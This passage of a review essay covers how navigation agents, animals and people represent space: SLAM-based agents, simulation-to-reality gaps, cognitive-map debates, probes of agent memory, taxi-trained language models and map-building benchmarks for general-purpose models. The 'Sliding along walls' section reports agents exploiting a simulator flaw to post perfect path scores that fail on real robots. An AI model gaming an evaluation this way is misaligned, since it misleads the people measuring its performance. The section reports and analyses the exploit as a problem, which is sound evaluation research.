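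In *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM*, Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches and replaced the agent's perfect sensor with odometry whose errors were modelled on those of a real robot. In their system, one network draws a top-down map of the area in the camera's view, and another estimates the pose by comparing successive maps. A "global policy" uses the accumulated map to pick a distant destination. An ordinary path planner then finds a route there, and a "local policy" chooses each move.

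The agent had 1,000 steps to see as much of an unfamiliar building as it could. It covered 94.8% of the area on average, against 78.9% for the best agent without this structure. Chaplot and colleagues then replaced or removed parts:

| Version | All buildings | Large buildings only |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| Frontier exploration instead of the global policy | 92.5% | 78.2% |
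| No pose estimator, raw odometry only | 91.6% | 77.1% |

Even with Yamauchi's 1997 method in place of the learned policy, the system beat the best unstructured agent by more than 13 points. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from its explicit map and planner, and learning where to explore mattered mainly in large buildings. Without retraining, the same system reached given coordinates in 95% of PointGoal episodes with an SPL of 0.846, and it won the 2019 Habitat challenge.

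Active Neural SLAM does less than the SLAM systems described earlier. Its pose estimator compares only the latest two views, which makes it a form of learned odometry, and nothing in the design corrects old parts of the map when the agent returns to them. The coverage score doesn't directly measure this difference because it counts the floor area that has come within 3.2 metres of the agent's view, whether or not the agent put that area in the right place on its map.

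### Sliding along walls

The winning scores in such challenges were useful only if they predicted how well agents would perform on a real robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested this with nine trained agents. They put cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three arrangements, scanned each one into Habitat, and ran the same PointGoal episodes in the real room and its simulated copy, 810 runs in all. With the settings of the 2019 challenge, the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

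One cause was that Habitat let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it at an angle, and the agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The simulator also measured each move as a straight line from its start to its end, and that line could pass through the obstacle. An agent's recorded path could therefore be shorter than the shortest physically possible path, and SPL counted it as perfect. The shortcuts fail on a real robot because it stops when its bumper touches a wall.

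Kadian and colleagues searched for the simulator settings that best predicted the real scores. With sliding switched off, the correlation rose to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. Simulation ranked five of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, down from nine. These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the corrected simulator predicts real scores, because the researchers chose its settings using the same agents and the same room. The exploit also worked in other scanned buildings, where the SPL of one agent trained with sliding allowed fell from 0.66 to 0.35 once it could no longer slide.

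*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) notes that sliding is still Habitat's default. Most researchers turn it off, but one of the published methods whose code the paper examines left it on. R2R-CE also allows sliding, according to *SC²-WM* (2026), but RxR-CE, a similar benchmark with harder instructions, forbids it and gives the agent a wider body.

### In real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested three agents on ObjectGoal in six homes that were new to the robot. Each agent made 60 attempts to find an object such as a bed, a toilet or a potted plant. The classical agent built a map labelled with objects and explored the nearest frontier. The modular agent built the same map but had learned where to look for each kind of object. The end-to-end agent was a single network that chose moves directly from the camera's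 output.

| Agent | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The last row combines two versions of the end-to-end agent. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its trials in a real home, so Gervet and colleagues tested another version in the six homes. That version's score fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in the homes, a smaller drop than the row shows but still a severe one. Of the four versions they tried, the worst in simulation performed best in reality, while the best in simulation was among the worst.

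Gervet and colleagues attribute the difference to the input each agent used to make decisions. Simulated pictures of a living room do not look quite like real ones, but a top-down map of the room looks much the same in simulation and reality. The learned part of the modular agent received only the map. Five of the modular agent's six real-world failures came from depth sensor errors that the simulator did not reproduce, such as those caused by reflections in mirrors.

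In both of these real-world studies, the robot's position came from Hector SLAM, a conventional program that uses a laser scanner. Kadian and colleagues measured its error at about 7 centimetres, compared with 40 for the robot's own odometry. The agents being tested therefore did not have to work out their own position in the real world either. The modular agent's 90% success rate shows that it could search a home and plan a way through it, but not that it could keep track of where it was.

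### Single-camera agents in 2026

Many recent agents are large vision-language models further trained to follow instructions. Mistral AI's *Robostral Navigate* has 8 billion parameters and uses one colour camera, without depth data. For each move, it selects a point in the current image and a direction to face on arrival. If the target is out of view, it outputs a displacement in metres instead. Mistral trained it entirely in simulation, first on about 400,000 trajectories in 6,000 scenes and then by trial and error.

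Mistral AI's navigation model succeeded in 76.6% of R2R-CE episodes in buildings it had not seen in training. According to Mistral AI, that was 9.7 percentage points better than the best previous single-camera system and 4.5 points better than the best system using depth or several cameras. *Robostral Navigate* (2026) reports a slightly higher success rate of 77.4%, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 74.2%. The model also reached 75.1% on RxR-CE, where agents can't slide along obstacles, so its success evidently does not depend on sliding.

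The *X-Nav Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 70.5% success and 65.1% SPL on R2R-CE for a humanoid robot's navigation model. It lists these as the best figures among the single-camera methods it compares, but Robostral Navigate's published scores are higher. The test has 1,839 episodes, so chance would rarely move a score by more than about two points, and the gap between the two models is probably real. Scores for general-purpose models can be much less certain. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) uses samples of 100 episodes, which give a margin of error of about eight points.

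These are simulated scores, and the gap that Gervet and colleagues found has not closed for every system. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-following agents on a robot in ten real scenes. One agent, which chose moves directly from colour images, fell from 61% success in simulation to 22% in the real scenes. Another, with separate stages for planning and control, achieved 51% in the real scenes. Robostral Navigate is much stronger in simulation than the first agent, so it may not suffer the same drop.

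When judging spatial competence, the kind of task matters more than a few points of success rate. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) contrasts R2R-CE, where the agent follows route instructions, with object search, where it gets no guidance about the route. An agent told to leave the lobby, walk down the corridor and enter the supply room can match each phrase to what it sees in turn. It never has to close a loop, find a shortcut or say where the lobby now lies, so it can get within three metres of the right shelf without anything like an internal map.

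## Does finding the way show that there is a map inside?

An animal that reaches its goal by a route it has never taken seems to have a map in its head. The psychologist Edward Tolman drew this inference about rats in the first half of the twentieth century. In one of his mazes, three paths of different lengths led to food, and the two shorter ones shared their last stretch. When Tolman blocked that stretch, most rats that reached the block by the shortest path turned back and took the longest, without trying the middle one, which was also blocked. In a later experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. Tolman then closed it and opened eighteen straight paths that fanned out from the start. The path the rats chose most often ended close to where the food had been.

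Tolman concluded that rats form a cognitive map. In *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, Bennett (1996) found that researchers used the term in two main ways. For Tolman and the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, it meant a powerful memory of landmarks that lets an animal take new shortcuts. For the psychologist Randy Gallistel, it meant any representation of space in an animal. According to Bennett, O'Keefe and Nadel also used new shortcuts as their practical test for telling animals with maps from animals that only know routes.

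Tolman's shortcut experiment is weaker evidence for an internal map than it looks, because a lamp stood near the food and a rat could have simply headed for the light. *Navigating space and the developing mind*, a recent review, credits Tolman with inspiring the whole field but concludes that his shortcut results did not strictly prove that rats have a map.

Brain recordings gave the idea firmer support. Epstein's *Navigation, Cognitive Spatial Models, and the Mind* summarises the main discoveries in rodents. Place cells fire according to where the animal is, head direction cells work like a compass, and grid cells provide a metric coordinate system even without visual input. Researchers have since found similar cells in people. Epstein takes the 2014 Nobel Prize for place and grid cells as confirmation of Tolman's premise. The cells show that a rat's brain tracks the rat's location, but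 they do not show how the rat chose its path.

### Shortcuts without a map

A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight home. It does this by *path integration*, which means keeping track of its position by adding up its own movements. According to Epstein, the ant in effect counts its steps, and takes its direction from the sun, with an internal clock to correct for the sun's movement. If the ant walks a distance *d*ᵢ in direction *θ*ᵢ on each leg of its trip, its position relative to the nest is

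*x* = Σ *d*ᵢ cos *θ*ᵢ,  *y* = Σ *d*ᵢ sin *θ*ᵢ

and the way home is (−*x*, −*y*). After 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away in a straight line that the ant has never walked. By O'Keefe and Nadel's test this looks like a map, yet the ant needs only two numbers and no information about what lies in between. If an experimenter picks the ant up and puts it down somewhere else, it runs the same distance in the same direction and misses the nest.

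An animal that stores several such vectors can also work out direct routes between the places they lead to. Suppose a bee remembers one flower patch 30 metres east of its hive and another 40 metres north. Subtracting the first vector from the second gives the direct flight from the first patch to the second, 50 metres to the north-west. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, showed that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home. The researchers consider these memories a plausible basis for the shortcuts that bees take.

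Many other strategies can look like map use. *The Map's Design* (2025) describes a squirrel that could find an apple tree by going from a brick house to a tin shed, then to a wooden fence, then to the tree. At each landmark, the squirrel only has to remember the next one.

| Strategy | What the navigator stores | What it can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for a beacon | The look of a landmark near the goal | Approach from any side | The landmark is out of view |
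| Chaining landmarks | A sequence of landmarks | Repeat a familiar route | Something blocks one link |
| Path integration | One distance and direction | Return by a new, direct way | Someone moves the navigator, or drift builds up |
| Combining stored vectors | Positions of a few places | Take new shortcuts between them | An obstacle lies on the direct line |
| Following walls | Which side the wall is on | Get round obstacles in an unknown building | The wall leads a long way round |

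Bennett argued that experimenters had failed for at least fifteen years to rule out such explanations, and that biologists should stop using the term "cognitive map". In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built an artificial neural network that navigates as insects do, using path integration and a bank of independent landmark memories. A separate motivation network helps determine which memory is active, and no part of the system holds an overall layout.

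Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, defends the opposite view. Using radar tracking of flying bees and studies of how they follow one another's dances, he argues that bees remember landscapes as a network of places within a metric layout. Part of the dispute is about definitions. A list of flower patches with coordinates measured from the hive is a small landmark map of the kind used in SLAM, and by Gallistel's definition even the ant's two numbers might count as a map.

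*Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, which models part of the insect brain, offers a stricter and more useful criterion. Under this criterion, a map must link views and positions in both directions, so that the agent can recall a position from a familiar view and predict a view from a position. SLAM programs meet it because they recognise places and predict what the sensor should detect there. The modelled circuit reaches its goals without doing either, and nobody has yet found cells in insects comparable to place and grid cells.

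### Do people have metric maps?

People know more about a building than an ant knows about a desert, but they may still not have a floor plan in their heads. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let people explore a new environment freely and then asked them to find targets. The routes and detours people took most often were ones they had not travelled while exploring, so they had not just memorised routes. When several routes had the same pattern of connections, they usually chose the shortest in metres. Chrastil and Warren concluded that people learn a *labelled graph*, a network of places and paths with rough local distances and angles attached.

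Unlike a flat map, a labelled graph can hold measurements that contradict one another. Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, used this difference to test which of the two people rely on. People wearing virtual-reality headsets walked through a hedge maze containing two "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze without any visible break. Suppose the ordinary path between two hedges is a straight 10 metres, and a wormhole joins them in 2. No flat map can show both distances, but a graph can store both. Walkers often noticed nothing odd, and they remembered the impossible connections as part of the maze. Warren and colleagues took this as evidence that people's spatial knowledge is a labelled graph.

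A later reanalysis weakened that conclusion. It flattened the labelled graph onto a plane with as little distortion as possible, and the resulting map predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the graph did. Flattening the graph in this way is close to what the back end of a SLAM system does with a pose graph. A person's labelled graph may therefore be a pose graph that the brain has optimised only in part or not at all. However, Glennerster (2020), in *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments*, found that when people pointed to targets in a maze with wormholes, a model that let each region rotate independently fitted better than a distorted flat map. The geometry of human spatial memory is still in dispute, even though psychologists can question their subjects and have studied them for decades.

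### Agents without an explicit map

Robot designers long treated mapping as essential. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) built an agent without a mapping component to test this. A neural network with a recurrent memory chose the agent's moves in the PointGoal task, which took place in unfamiliar simulated buildings.

When the agent received its exact position, it succeeded in 99.8% of episodes despite noisy cameras and imprecise movement. Its SPL was 80%, compared with only 84% for a planner with the true map under the same conditions. Partsey and colleagues then replaced the position sensor with a second network for visual odometry, which estimated each movement from two successive images and the action taken. They trained this network on up to five million image pairs, adding mirror images and reversed turns as extra examples.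 On the public challenge for this task, success rose from the previous best of 71.7% to 94%, and SPL from 53% to 74%.

The agent works much like the ant. It starts with a vector to the goal and updates it after every move, but has no mechanism for closing loops. That was enough for short trips on which stopping within 36 centimetres of the goal counted as success. Partsey and colleagues concluded only that an *explicit* map, one that designers build in, may be unnecessary. Their agent could still have learned a map in its recurrent memory during training. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) redesigns the recurrent units in this kind of memory to help robots travel further without a map.

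### Maps in the memories of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) looked for a map in an agent that was not designed to build one. The agent had no camera, so it could not recognise landmarks or places by sight. At each step it received the goal's coordinates, its own exact position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal when it was near the goal. Its memory was a standard recurrent network with no built-in spatial structure. It trained for about two billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, with rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

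In 1,008 episodes in 18 new buildings, the blind agent succeeded 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera. Its routes were longer, with an SPL of 62.9% against 83.0%. Wijmans and colleagues compared the blind agent with a "Bug" algorithm that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Even when they gave this algorithm the direction to turn at each wall, its SPL was only 46%.

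The blind agent also followed walls, but it relied heavily on memory. When Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the latest observation, it almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of travel. The agent had no touch sensor, yet a simple classifier could detect from the agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether its last move had caused a collision.

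Two experiments tested whether the memory held a map. In one, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw an occupancy grid of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, using only the agent's final memory. The overlap with the true grid averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network moved along the same paths. The decoder often drew a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, forming a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that some of this came from the decoder's training on floor plans. A blind agent that had touched only one wall could not have detected the other.

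In the other experiment, a second blind agent, which had learned to navigate with such memories, received a copy of the first agent's final memory. It then attempted the same trip in the same building, and its SPL was 85.0%. The fairest comparison is a second agent that started with an empty memory, which scored about 72%. That score was so high partly because second agents attempted only trips that the first agent had completed. The copied memory therefore added about 13 points.

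The memory helped just as much on the trip back from the goal to the start, which a stored list of moves would not easily explain. The second agent also skipped most of the loops the first had made while searching. When the first agent's route had been inefficient, the second agent's path lay on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point of that route, or 55 centimetres on the way back. Wijmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory includes guesses about places the first agent never visited, for instance that an agent can cut diagonally across a room.

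These are modest shortcuts, and much of the gain may come from skipping dead ends. The memory also retained detours poorly, so a decoder had more trouble recovering the agent's earlier positions when they lay on one. A record of the useful parts of a route, with their coordinates, might explain most of these results. It would still be a spatial representation, but much sparser than a floor plan.

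Wijmans and colleagues infer that mapping may be a "natural solution" to navigation that animals and machines arrive at independently. Their test of agents with a depth camera gives reason for caution. The decoder's output overlapped slightly less with the true grid when it used the trained agent's memory than when it used an untrained agent's (40.1% against 42.9%), although the trained agent's memory gave better results by another measure. Agents that can see a doorway may have little need to remember it. The blind agent also received its exact position throughout, so it never had to solve the localisation half of SLAM.

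### What a probe proves

The map decoder is a *probe*, a method of finding out what a system represents. A successful probe shows that the agent's memory contains information about the layout that the probe can extract, but not that the agent uses it. A video of a walk through an office contains enough information for DROID-SLAM to work out the camera's path and the shape of the rooms, but the video file itself cannot navigate. The more powerful the probe, the more of the layout it may be working out itself.

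Researchers compare trained networks with untrained ones, and simple probes with complex ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied a linear probe and a small neural network probe to an agent's internal activity in grid worlds. On 11 × 11 grids, the neural network probe identified 75.7% of cells correctly and the linear probe 39.1%. The neural network probe found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but recovered the walls poorly. A map without walls gives the direction to the goal but is little help in finding a way round an obstacle. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) recovered a foraging agent's position as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. This is good evidence of memory, but it does not by itself show whether the agent used that information.

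To find out whether a system uses information, researchers have to change the information and see whether behaviour changes to match. Copying the blind agent's memory to a second agent was a step towards this, but the second agent had been trained separately to read such memories. Its success therefore shows only that some agent can use the information. The evidence that the first agent used its own memory comes from shortening that memory, which removes all older information, whether or not it is part of a map.

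Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, intervened more selectively. Their agent saw only the nine squares around it and learned to solve random 10 × 10 mazes, reaching the goal in 96% of new ones. They identified the directions in its memory that correlated best with the shape of its paths, then set those directions to values recorded on the best route. The agent then settled on a successful route after about 50 steps instead of 250, even when Jin and Jia replaced the rest of its memory with noise. The advantage disappeared when they scrambled the path-related part and kept the rest.

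This shows that the agent acts on that part of its memory. But Jin and Jia chose that part because it correlated with paths, and they filled it with values from a good path, so it may hold a route rather than a layout. To tell the two apart, they could move the goal after inserting the memory and see whether the agent finds an efficient new route. Researchers have also run causal tests on larger vision-language agents that follow instructions. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) intervened on inputs and internal activity to measure how images, instructions and memory each affect an agent's moves, and used the same technique to help a real robot recover from errors.

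### The taxi model

The best-known evidence against inferring a map from good navigation comes from models trained on taxi rides. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned rides through Manhattan into sequences that list the origin and destination, followed by compass directions. They trained language models from scratch to predict the next turn. One learned from shortest paths and another from random walks between the same kinds of places.

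The models did well on the usual tests of whether a model has learned a city's layout. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path in 97% of rides between new pairs of places.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. Two taxi rides that have reached the same corner and share a destination have the same possible continuations. The test resembles loop closure because the model must recognise that two routes have led to the same place. The random-walk model passed for only half of the places tested, and the shortest-path model for a tenth.

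They also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's rides. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Adding errors to correct rides at the model's error rate produced a far more accurate map, so occasional slips could not explain these flaws. Finally, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if a road had closed. The table gives the share of rides that stayed valid.

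| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Shortest-path model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. A reanalysis from September 2026 points to a different fault in the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that bad routes can come from a bad map or from losing one's place on a good map, and that it is impossible to tell which from the routes alone.

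The researchers looked inside the random-walk model and found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every intersection. To test whether the model used these patterns, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's current intersection, added the pattern for another intersection next to the goal, and checked the model's next move. In 200 test scenes, the model made the correct move for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections. It is hard to explain why the edit would produce the correct move for a different place unless the pattern represents that place. Damaging a memory would be weaker evidence, because damage might disrupt behaviour for many other reasons.

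The model also represented the streets between intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases. They also found a "goal compass", a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant goals.

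Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to crowding. The patterns for some 4,500 intersections overlap, and late in a long ride, far from the goal, the signal for the true position weakens until another intersection's pattern can override it. The reconstruction test made this more likely, because its rides started a median of 32 moves from the goal, compared with 9 in training. When they strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in their hardest detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of position explains only some of the model's failures there. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also reports substantial gains from a differently shaped network with more layers. Its test rides stayed within the range of distances covered in training.

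The original conclusion still looks right for the shortest-path model. The teleporting edit worked in most scenes at only 14.9% of that model's intersections, compared with 94.0% for the random-walk model.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in small grids whose layout was new each time. Their result is therefore more relevant to SLAM than the results from the taxi models, which learned one city from millions of rides. Their models read walks such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", in which the letter pairs name places. The researchers erased the internal record of all the direction words at different layers of the network. In a model trained on random walks, erasing this record in the early layers ruined the model's ability to complete longer loops, but erasing it at the eighth of twelve layers or later made no difference.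 By then the model had evidently converted the directions into positions. Models trained to find shortest paths depended on the direction words to some extent in every layer, which suggests that they kept adding up movements, as the ant does.

In both studies, the training that rewarded efficient routes produced the weaker map, though the grids had only sixteen places and nobody has shown that the same holds for agents in real buildings. Testing the taxi models only on ordinary rides would have given no reason to prefer the random-walk model's map, but adding a detour at one turn in a hundred was enough to separate the two models.

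## Can general-purpose models explore a building and hold a correct map of it?

The blind agents and taxi models of the previous section learned to navigate by practising on huge numbers of steps or rides. General-purpose models have had no such practice, but researchers can test one as an embodied agent by letting it choose each move of a camera through a simulated building and asking it to write down its map. A bad map can result from misjudged movement, incomplete exploration, forgetting or a failure to notice changes. Each test below isolates some of these faults better than others.

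### Judging movement from video

A model would have to work out how it has moved from successive images to keep track of its position without help. *EgoDyn-Bench* (Schäfer, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 three-second driving clips, half real and half simulated. Each model saw ten frames from a clip and answered 14 kinds of question about the car's movement, such as which way it turned and whether it braked before turning. A program derived the correct answers from the car's recorded speed, acceleration and turning rate.

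The score was *balanced accuracy*, which averages the success rates for each possible answer, so a model can't raise its score by always giving the most common one. On a question with three possible answers, a model that always answers "straight" gets all the straight clips right and all the others wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 33%.

For comparison, Schäfer and colleagues ran a conventional visual odometry program, which has no learned components and can answer only six of the 14 kinds of question. On those six it scored 63.8%, compared with 59.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55.1% for GPT-5.1. The researchers conclude that simple geometric methods beat general-purpose models, but only this program clearly did. Of the other three methods they tried, one tied with Gemini 3 Pro and two scored below both models.

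Across all 14 kinds of question, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 38.9% with the frames in order, 39.0% with the frames shuffled and 33.5% with no images. A system that followed the movement from frame to frame would have done worse on shuffled frames, so Qwen was probably judging from the general look of the scene. For example, an empty motorway suggests high speed in any frame order.

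Scores rose when the researchers supplied the car's movement as text. Adding a table of speeds, accelerations and turning rates to the images raised Qwen's balanced accuracy from 38.9% to 62.2%, and its accuracy on the order of events from 39.3% to 76.7%. The model evidently understood the questions and could reason about movement once it had the figures. A list of the car's positions and headings, which is what a SLAM program outputs, raised the score only to 46.6%. Dividing each distance in such a list by the time taken gives the speeds, but the model mostly failed to do this.

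### Exploring three rooms

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, tested whether models can build a map through their own exploration, with no other goal. Their standard layout has three connected rooms, each a grid of 6 × 6 squares containing four objects. Every object has whole-number coordinates and faces north, south, east or west. The model starts at a random place, knowing the number of rooms and the names of all twelve objects. It can turn, go to an object it can see, or observe what lies in a 90° field of view. It decides when to stop, up to a limit of 20 steps.

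Each layout exists in two versions. In the text version, the model might read that a chair is "front-left and near", where "near" means within two squares. In the visual version, the model gets a rendered picture and has to judge the direction and distance itself. Comparing results from the two versions separates perception errors from reasoning errors.

For the text version, Zhang and colleagues calculate an *information gain* score, which measures how far the model's observations pin down the layout:

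*E* = 1 − Σ log₂ *C*ᵢ / (*N* log₂ *M*)

Here *N* is the number of objects, *M* is the number of squares where an object could be at the start, and *C*ᵢ is the number of squares still possible for object *i* given the model's observations. Suppose there are two objects and 100 squares. If the model has located one object exactly and never seen the other, the sum is 0 + log₂ 100, so the score is 0.5. The score is also 0.5 if the model has narrowed each object down to ten squares. A program calculates *C*ᵢ from the observations, so the score measures how well the model explored, regardless of what the model concluded from them.

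After exploring, the models answered nine kinds of question. Some were about routes, such as what the model would see after a given series of moves. Others required an overall map, such as giving the coordinates of every object. The models also answered these questions in a passive setting, where they read a scripted explorer's log instead of exploring. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

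| Who answered | Visual, scripted explorer | Visual, own exploration | Text, scripted explorer | Text, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 57.3 | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1 | 29.6 | 73.6 | 65.9 |
| Three people | not tested | 96.4 | not tested | 86.7 |

Every model did worse when it explored for itself. In the visual version, the scripted explorer turned to look in every direction at each stop and needed about 9 steps, while the models took about 14 or more. GPT-5.2 tended to go straight through each new door, leaving the room it had been in half examined. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked around a room before moving on, which probably explains why its performance dropped less.

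The scripted explorer's advantage did not come from collecting more observations. In the text version, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% when it read the scripted explorer's nine-step log and 72.0% when it explored alone for about eleven steps. In the visual version, GPT-5.2's loss from exploring alone grew from 8 points with two rooms to 12 with four.

In Zhang and colleagues' table, GPT-5.2 lost more points when given pictures instead of text than when it had to explore for itself, though they call active exploration the bottleneck. With the scripted explorer, it scored 33 points lower with pictures than with text. In the visual version, exploring for itself lowered its score by a third as much. People, by contrast, did better with pictures.

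In *Thinking on Maps* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), how agents stored their observations mattered more than which rule they used to explore. The agents moved through symbolic street maps of 15 cities, each 20 × 20 squares, and saw only the 5 × 5 squares around them. Switching between three rules for choosing the next place to visit changed the overall accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than two points, though Claude's varied by nine. Recording observations as a sequence or a network of places helped agents plan routes. These results do not contradict the finding that exploration matters, because a rule picked each destination, a program calculated the route, and exploration continued until the agent had visited every place of interest. No agent could therefore leave a room half examined, which was GPT-5.2's main fault in *Theory of Space*.

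### The maps the models wrote down

At each step, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write out a map giving the position and facing direction of every object seen so far. In the visual version, GPT-5.2 scored 72% for the positions of objects it had just seen, but only 42% for positions on its final map. Part of the drop may come from missing objects, which lower the final score, and part came from the model replacing earlier entries with worse ones. For both models, an object's recorded position got worse from one step to the next in about four out of ten checks. The measure counts any worsening, however small, so some of this may be harmless fluctuation. The models have no equivalent of a Kalman filter's gain, which protects well-established estimates from this.

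Accuracy was much lower for the direction an object faced. Even for objects it had just seen, GPT-5.2 was right only 33.5% of the time, while guessing among four directions would give 25%.

The map a model writes down may not match whatever it uses to answer questions. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true map, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so they can use a good map if they have one. But making them write out their own map before answering lowered their scores slightly. In the visual version, the quality of the written map correlated with the accuracy of the answers at 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models know somewhat more about the layout than they write down, and treat the written map as a useful but incomplete indication of that knowledge.

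### Moving the furniture

In another experiment, the researchers moved or turned four objects after the model had finished exploring, then sent it back in, with the record of its first visit, to find the changes. In the text version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both found nearly all the changes. In the visual version, GPT-5.2 scored 68% at identifying moved objects and 14% at identifying turned ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% and 24%.

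The models often kept the old entry on their maps, which Zhang and colleagues call "belief inertia". For objects that had turned, GPT-5.2 still gave the old direction 69% of the time in the visual version and Gemini 3 Pro 51%. In the text version, where the observation states the direction, the figures were only 5.5% and 7.9%. The models probably missed many of the turns in the visual version, because they can barely tell which way a chair faces there. This is a simpler explanation for the facing directions than the one the term implies, that the models saw the change and failed to overwrite their memory.

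The results for position are better evidence of inertia, because the models judge positions fairly well. The researchers checked whether the error that remained after the second visit pointed back towards the object's old place. On a scale from 0 (no pull towards the old place) to 1 (complete pull), GPT-5.2 averaged 0.35 with pictures and 0.13 with text, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.14 and 0.06.

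### With and without a notepad

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark known as EMRD, tests more recent models. Its November 2026 version covers three commercial models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol) and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. To limit costs, the researchers switched reasoning off for Claude and GPT and set it to low for Gemini, so the results may understate what these three models can do.

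The models completed 5,552 runs in 16 simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools of four to six rooms each. In each run, an evacuation alarm has sounded, and the model must check every room, map the objects and choose the safest room for people to gather in. The instructions give the number of rooms. At every step the model receives a picture, its position and heading relative to the start, and a message about whether its last move worked. It has ten moves per room. A simple agent that knew the building could see about 96% or more of the objects within that limit, so the limit does not explain why a model misses rooms.

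La Malfa and colleagues compared two kinds of memory. In one, a program keeps a notepad of rooms and objects, and the model receives the notepad, the current picture and its last three steps. An entry stays until the model deletes or replaces it. In the other, the model receives the whole conversation instead, including every earlier picture. Every ten steps, the researchers ask it to write out its map, then delete that answer so the model can't copy from it later.

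Each cell in the table gives the result with the notepad, then the result without it. The last row averages the results of the seven open-weight models that ran under both conditions.

| Model | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Seen objects on final map | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% / 100% | 80% / 81% | 90% / 88% | 0.56 / 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% / 95% | 57% / 78% | 77% / 43% | 1.58 / 1.39 |
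| GPT-6 Sol | 70% / 93% | 59% / 76% | 64% / 59% | 1.47 / 1.43 |
| Open-weight average | 51% / 57% | 38% / 42% | 56% / 29% | 4.0 / 3.6 |

Gemini 4 Argon nearly solved the exploration part. The open-weight models entered every room in only 4% of their runs with the notepad. Most of these models ended their runs too soon, while two wandered until they ran out of moves.

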